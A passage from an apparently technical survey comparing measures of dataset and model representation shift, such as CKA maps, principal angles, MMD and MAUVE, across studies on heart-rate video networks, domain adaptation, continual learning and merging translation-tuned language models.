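In *Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity*, Vance and Flynn (2024) tested what happens when one ignores this requirement, using networks that estimate heart rate from video. They divided five datasets into 21 domains, such as people playing a video game or holding a hand in ice water, then trained networks on each domain and tested them on the others. They compared three scores with the resulting heart-rate errors.

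| Score | What differs | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| CKA between the two datasets in one model | Data, with unrelated clips paired | −0.125 |
| Difference between two CKA maps from one model | Data, with each map using one dataset | 0.781 |
| CKA between two models on the test dataset | Model | −0.896 |

A useful score should correlate strongly with error, negatively if it measures similarity and positively if it measures difference. The direct comparison had almost no correlation with error. Vance and Flynn attribute this to incidental mismatches between the clips, for example in the phase of the pulse.

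A CKA map contains the CKA score for every pair of layers in the network, computed on a single dataset. The map difference is the average absolute difference between the two datasets' maps. Each CKA score compares two layers' responses to the same clips, so the pairing is valid. The map difference needs no heart-rate labels from the new domain, but the score with the strongest correlation needs them because it requires a second model trained on that domain.

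The maps miss some differences that principal angles detect. Rotating one dataset's activations in any layer leaves its map unchanged, so two datasets could occupy perpendicular directions and still have identical maps. The correlation also depended on the training domain, and was 0.94 for one dataset but −0.04 for networks trained on videos in which a pulsating light shone on people's faces to fool the system. When Vance and Flynn used the map difference to choose a model for each new domain, the average error was 6.9 beats per minute, compared with 7.3 across all the available models and 5.5 if they had always picked the best one.

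### Subspaces in domain adaptation

Researchers compared datasets by their subspaces well before they compared language model checkpoints this way. Domain adaptation uses labelled examples from a source domain, such as product photographs from a shop's website, to build a classifier for a target domain, such as webcam pictures, which may have no labels.

Gong, Shi and colleagues (2012), in *Geodesic Flow Kernel for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, compute a PCA subspace for each domain and the shortest path between them through the Grassmannian. Let Φ(t) be the subspace at position t, from the source at t = 0 to the target at t = 1. Their method projects two images' features, x and y, onto every subspace along the path and adds up the dot products:

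similarity(x, y) = ∫₀¹ (Φ(t)ᵀx) · (Φ(t)ᵀy) dt

A direction that both domains share stays in every projection, while one found only in the source gradually drops out, so a classifier based on this similarity relies more on what the domains have in common. Unlike an earlier method by Gopalan and colleagues, this one doesn't require choosing a number of intermediate subspaces, because the integral has an exact formula in terms of the principal angles.

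They also propose a score for choosing among several source datasets. It multiplies each principal angle by a measure of how differently the two domains are distributed along the corresponding directions, and averages the results. In their experiments, datasets with lower scores tended to adapt better. But if the two subspaces coincide, every angle is 0, so the score is 0 however differently the domains are distributed within the subspace.

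Fernando, Habrard and colleagues (2014), in *Subspace Alignment For Domain Adaptation*, dispense with the path. They look for the matrix M that brings the source directions V₁ as close as possible to the target directions V₂, by minimising ‖V₁M − V₂‖². The answer is

M = V₁ᵀV₂

This is the same table of cosines used to compute the principal angles. If the two domains are the same, M is the identity matrix and the method changes nothing.

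In this work, the procedure that turned an image into features stayed fixed, so any angle between the subspaces came from the data.

### Shift detectors that don't use subspaces

Most tools for detecting a change in the data compare two samples without computing a subspace. A common one is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Given a function that scores how similar two points are,

MMD² = average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples

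This measure is close to 0 when the samples come from the same distribution. With a suitable similarity function, it can detect a shift in the average or a change in the distribution's shape within the same directions, both of which a centred subspace distance misses.

For each image given to an image classifier, *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) multiplies every weight in a layer by the activation that enters it. This gives a table of how strongly the image activates each connection. The method averages these tables over the training images of each class and measures how far each image's table is from each average, so a classifier with ten classes gives ten distances per image. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, then checks whether each distance is distributed differently in the old and new images.

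This generally detected changes in the images better than running the same tests on the classifier's output probabilities, often by a wide margin. Arnal and colleagues did not expect an advantage when only the class proportions change, since the outputs already summarise the class well, and they found none in their experiments.

Other detectors examine a window of recent inputs. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) sets thresholds on a classifier's confidence and calculates bounds on the share of familiar inputs that should exceed them. The method reports a shift when the share in a window violates these bounds. In tests on ImageNet, it performed at least as well as Kolmogorov–Smirnov and MMD tests and used about 100,000 times less computing time, because it doesn't go back to the original data for each window.

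Both methods assume that the model stays fixed. If a developer fine-tunes it, its confidence and activations may change on familiar inputs too, which could trigger the alarm even though the data hasn't changed. *Hopscotch* (2025) uses MMD, a statistic also used to detect new data, to measure the effect of editing a model. It compares the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B with those of versions from which it has removed some attention blocks. At layer 19, the MMD was 0.26 after the removal and 0.11 when the method also rescaled what remained.

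A separate, frozen encoder avoids this ambiguity. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a way to detect customers who query a language model to copy it. Each query may look normal, so the detector compares whole windows of queries with normal traffic, using embeddings from sentence encoders. Updating the language model wouldn't change those embeddings. But they may miss a difference between prompts that matters only to the monitored model.

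### Shift measures on language models

Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, compare several tests on the hidden states of language models, where they treat the prompt's tokens as a reference sample and the response's tokens as a possibly shifted one. A response that strays far from its source may be a hallucination. Their own test pools the two samples and counts how many reference points have another reference point as their nearest neighbour. With n₁ reference points among n in total, the count expected by chance is

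n₁(n₁ − 1) / (n − 1)

For 100 prompt tokens and 100 response tokens this is about 50, and a count near 100 would mean the two groups hardly mix. The test was competitive with MMD and three other methods, and it needs less computation than MMD on large samples. But the formula assumes the points are independent, and neighbouring tokens in a text are not, so a difference may look more significant than it is.

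The best evidence on how shifts in real prompts relate to performance comes from *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026). Seegmiller and Preum grouped prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 by date, type of user or location, which gave 192 combinations of training and test prompts. Of four main measures of shift, MAUVE best distinguished real shifts from random differences. MAUVE compares how two sets of texts are distributed in an embedding space, and a score near 0 means a large shift. The average score was 0.54 between time periods and 0.05 between locations.

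Fine-tuning three base models on each of 27 training sets gave 81 models. GPT-4o judged each model against one trained on prompts from the test setting. The models trained elsewhere lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the training and test prompts came from different groups of users. Both the shift and the share of comparisons lost grew with the time between training and test prompts.

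This design separates the two questions. MAUVE compares old and new prompts, while the contest compares two models on the same new prompts. The contest is like comparing B with D, but it uses answers instead of activations. Seegmiller and Preum didn't measure principal angles, and none of these studies shows whether angles would predict the losses better or worse than MAUVE.

### A fixed probe set across twenty tasks

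A change in the model is especially easy to confuse with a change in the data when training uses a changing stream of data, because both change together. Si and Qin avoided this by using held-out examples from the first task at every checkpoint. In the four-cell design, this means they repeatedly compared A with C, so any drift had to come from the network. Their image network learned 20 tasks of five categories each, and a recurrent network (one that processes a sequence step by step) learned 18 simple cognitive tasks.

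Si and Qin also used group normalisation instead of batch normalisation, to remove a less obvious way for the data to affect the result. Batch normalisation, which many image networks use, stores running averages of the activations seen in training. These averages would change with the tasks, so the activations on the old images would shift even if no weight changed. Group normalisation computes its statistics separately for each image.

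The amount of drift in the first task's representations depended on how the training method protected old knowledge. Replay, which mixes in stored examples of earlier tasks, retained those tasks best but still allowed steady drift. A method that penalises changes in the network's outputs allowed an intermediate amount of drift. One that strongly penalises changes to important weights almost stopped the drift, but the network then learned later tasks poorly.

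To test the connection more directly, Si and Qin penalized changes in the first task's activations during replay. A stronger penalty reduced drift and left accuracy on the first task intact, but it lowered accuracy on each new task. Suppressing all drift as if it were damage may therefore make a model worse at learning. Si and Qin acknowledge that the penalty may also have restricted training in other ways, so the experiment doesn't prove that drift itself helps.

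Much of the drift under replay preserved the relations among the images. In the last three of the network's four stages, CKA between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.87 to 0.97, and it was still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks. The activations for individual images changed considerably more, as they would if the representation had largely rotated. Principal angles could have shown whether any rotation stayed within the original subspace, but the study doesn't report them.

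The first stage was an exception, with a CKA of only about 0.64 even between neighbouring checkpoints, although individual activations changed more slowly in early stages than in later ones. The study also has no counterpart to B and D, so it can't show whether the network changed more on images from the new tasks than on images from the old ones.

### Same neurons, different directions

In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen 2.5 3B on different data, one for each direction of translation between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu. They then merged the copies by combining their weights. Merging worked moderately well for translation into English. For translation out of English, even the best merged model scored only 23.7 on chrF, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 22.9 for the base model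 before fine-tuning and an average of 51.6 for the separate models.

The fine-tuned models used nearly the same neurons. Gain and colleagues recorded how often each neuron was active, and the cosine between models' rates was typically above 0.98 in the middle and upper layers. A high cosine is partly expected because rates are never negative. Two unrelated sets of rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a cosine of about 0.75.

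In the upper layers, however, the principal angles between the models' subspaces were large on the translated text. Both findings can hold at once. Suppose two neurons are each active on half the tokens. In one model they are active on the same half, and in the other on opposite halves. Their rates are identical, but the main directions of variation are perpendicular. (The study measured the rates inside each layer and the angles on the layer's overall output, so the two don't describe exactly the same neurons.)

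It is unclear whether the compared models received the same text. Gain and colleagues describe CKA as a comparison on shared inputs, but their formula for two fine-tuned models could also mean that the Hindi model received Hindi text while the Tamil model received Tamil text. The table gives CKA in the last layer.

| Training | Text measured | Base and fine-tuned model | Different fine-tuned models |
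|---|---|---|---|
| From English | English source | 0.59–0.61 | 0.95–0.97 |
| From English | Indian-language translation | 0.15–0.29 | 0.10–0.25 |
| Into English | Indian-language source | 0.43–0.55 | 0.43–0.62 |
| Into English | English translation | 0.69–0.82 | 0.78–0.89 |

In the last column, similarity is high where the models would share a language and lower where they might not. A difference in the data alone could produce this pattern. But the base and fine-tuned models read the same text, and CKA between them was also lowest on translations into Indian languages, so fine-tuning did change how the last layer represents that text. We can't tell from the table how much the fine-tuned models also differ from one another on identical text. Running the Hindi and Tamil models on both languages would measure this.

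An intervention gives better evidence that the upper layers matter for merging. Gain and colleagues replaced the merged model's last five layers with those of the model fine-tuned for the language in question, and the average score rose from 23.7 to 36.4. Replacing five randomly chosen earlier layers raised it only to 25.0. The difference places much of the conflict in the upper layers without relying on CKA or angles, but it doesn't show that the angles caused the conflict.
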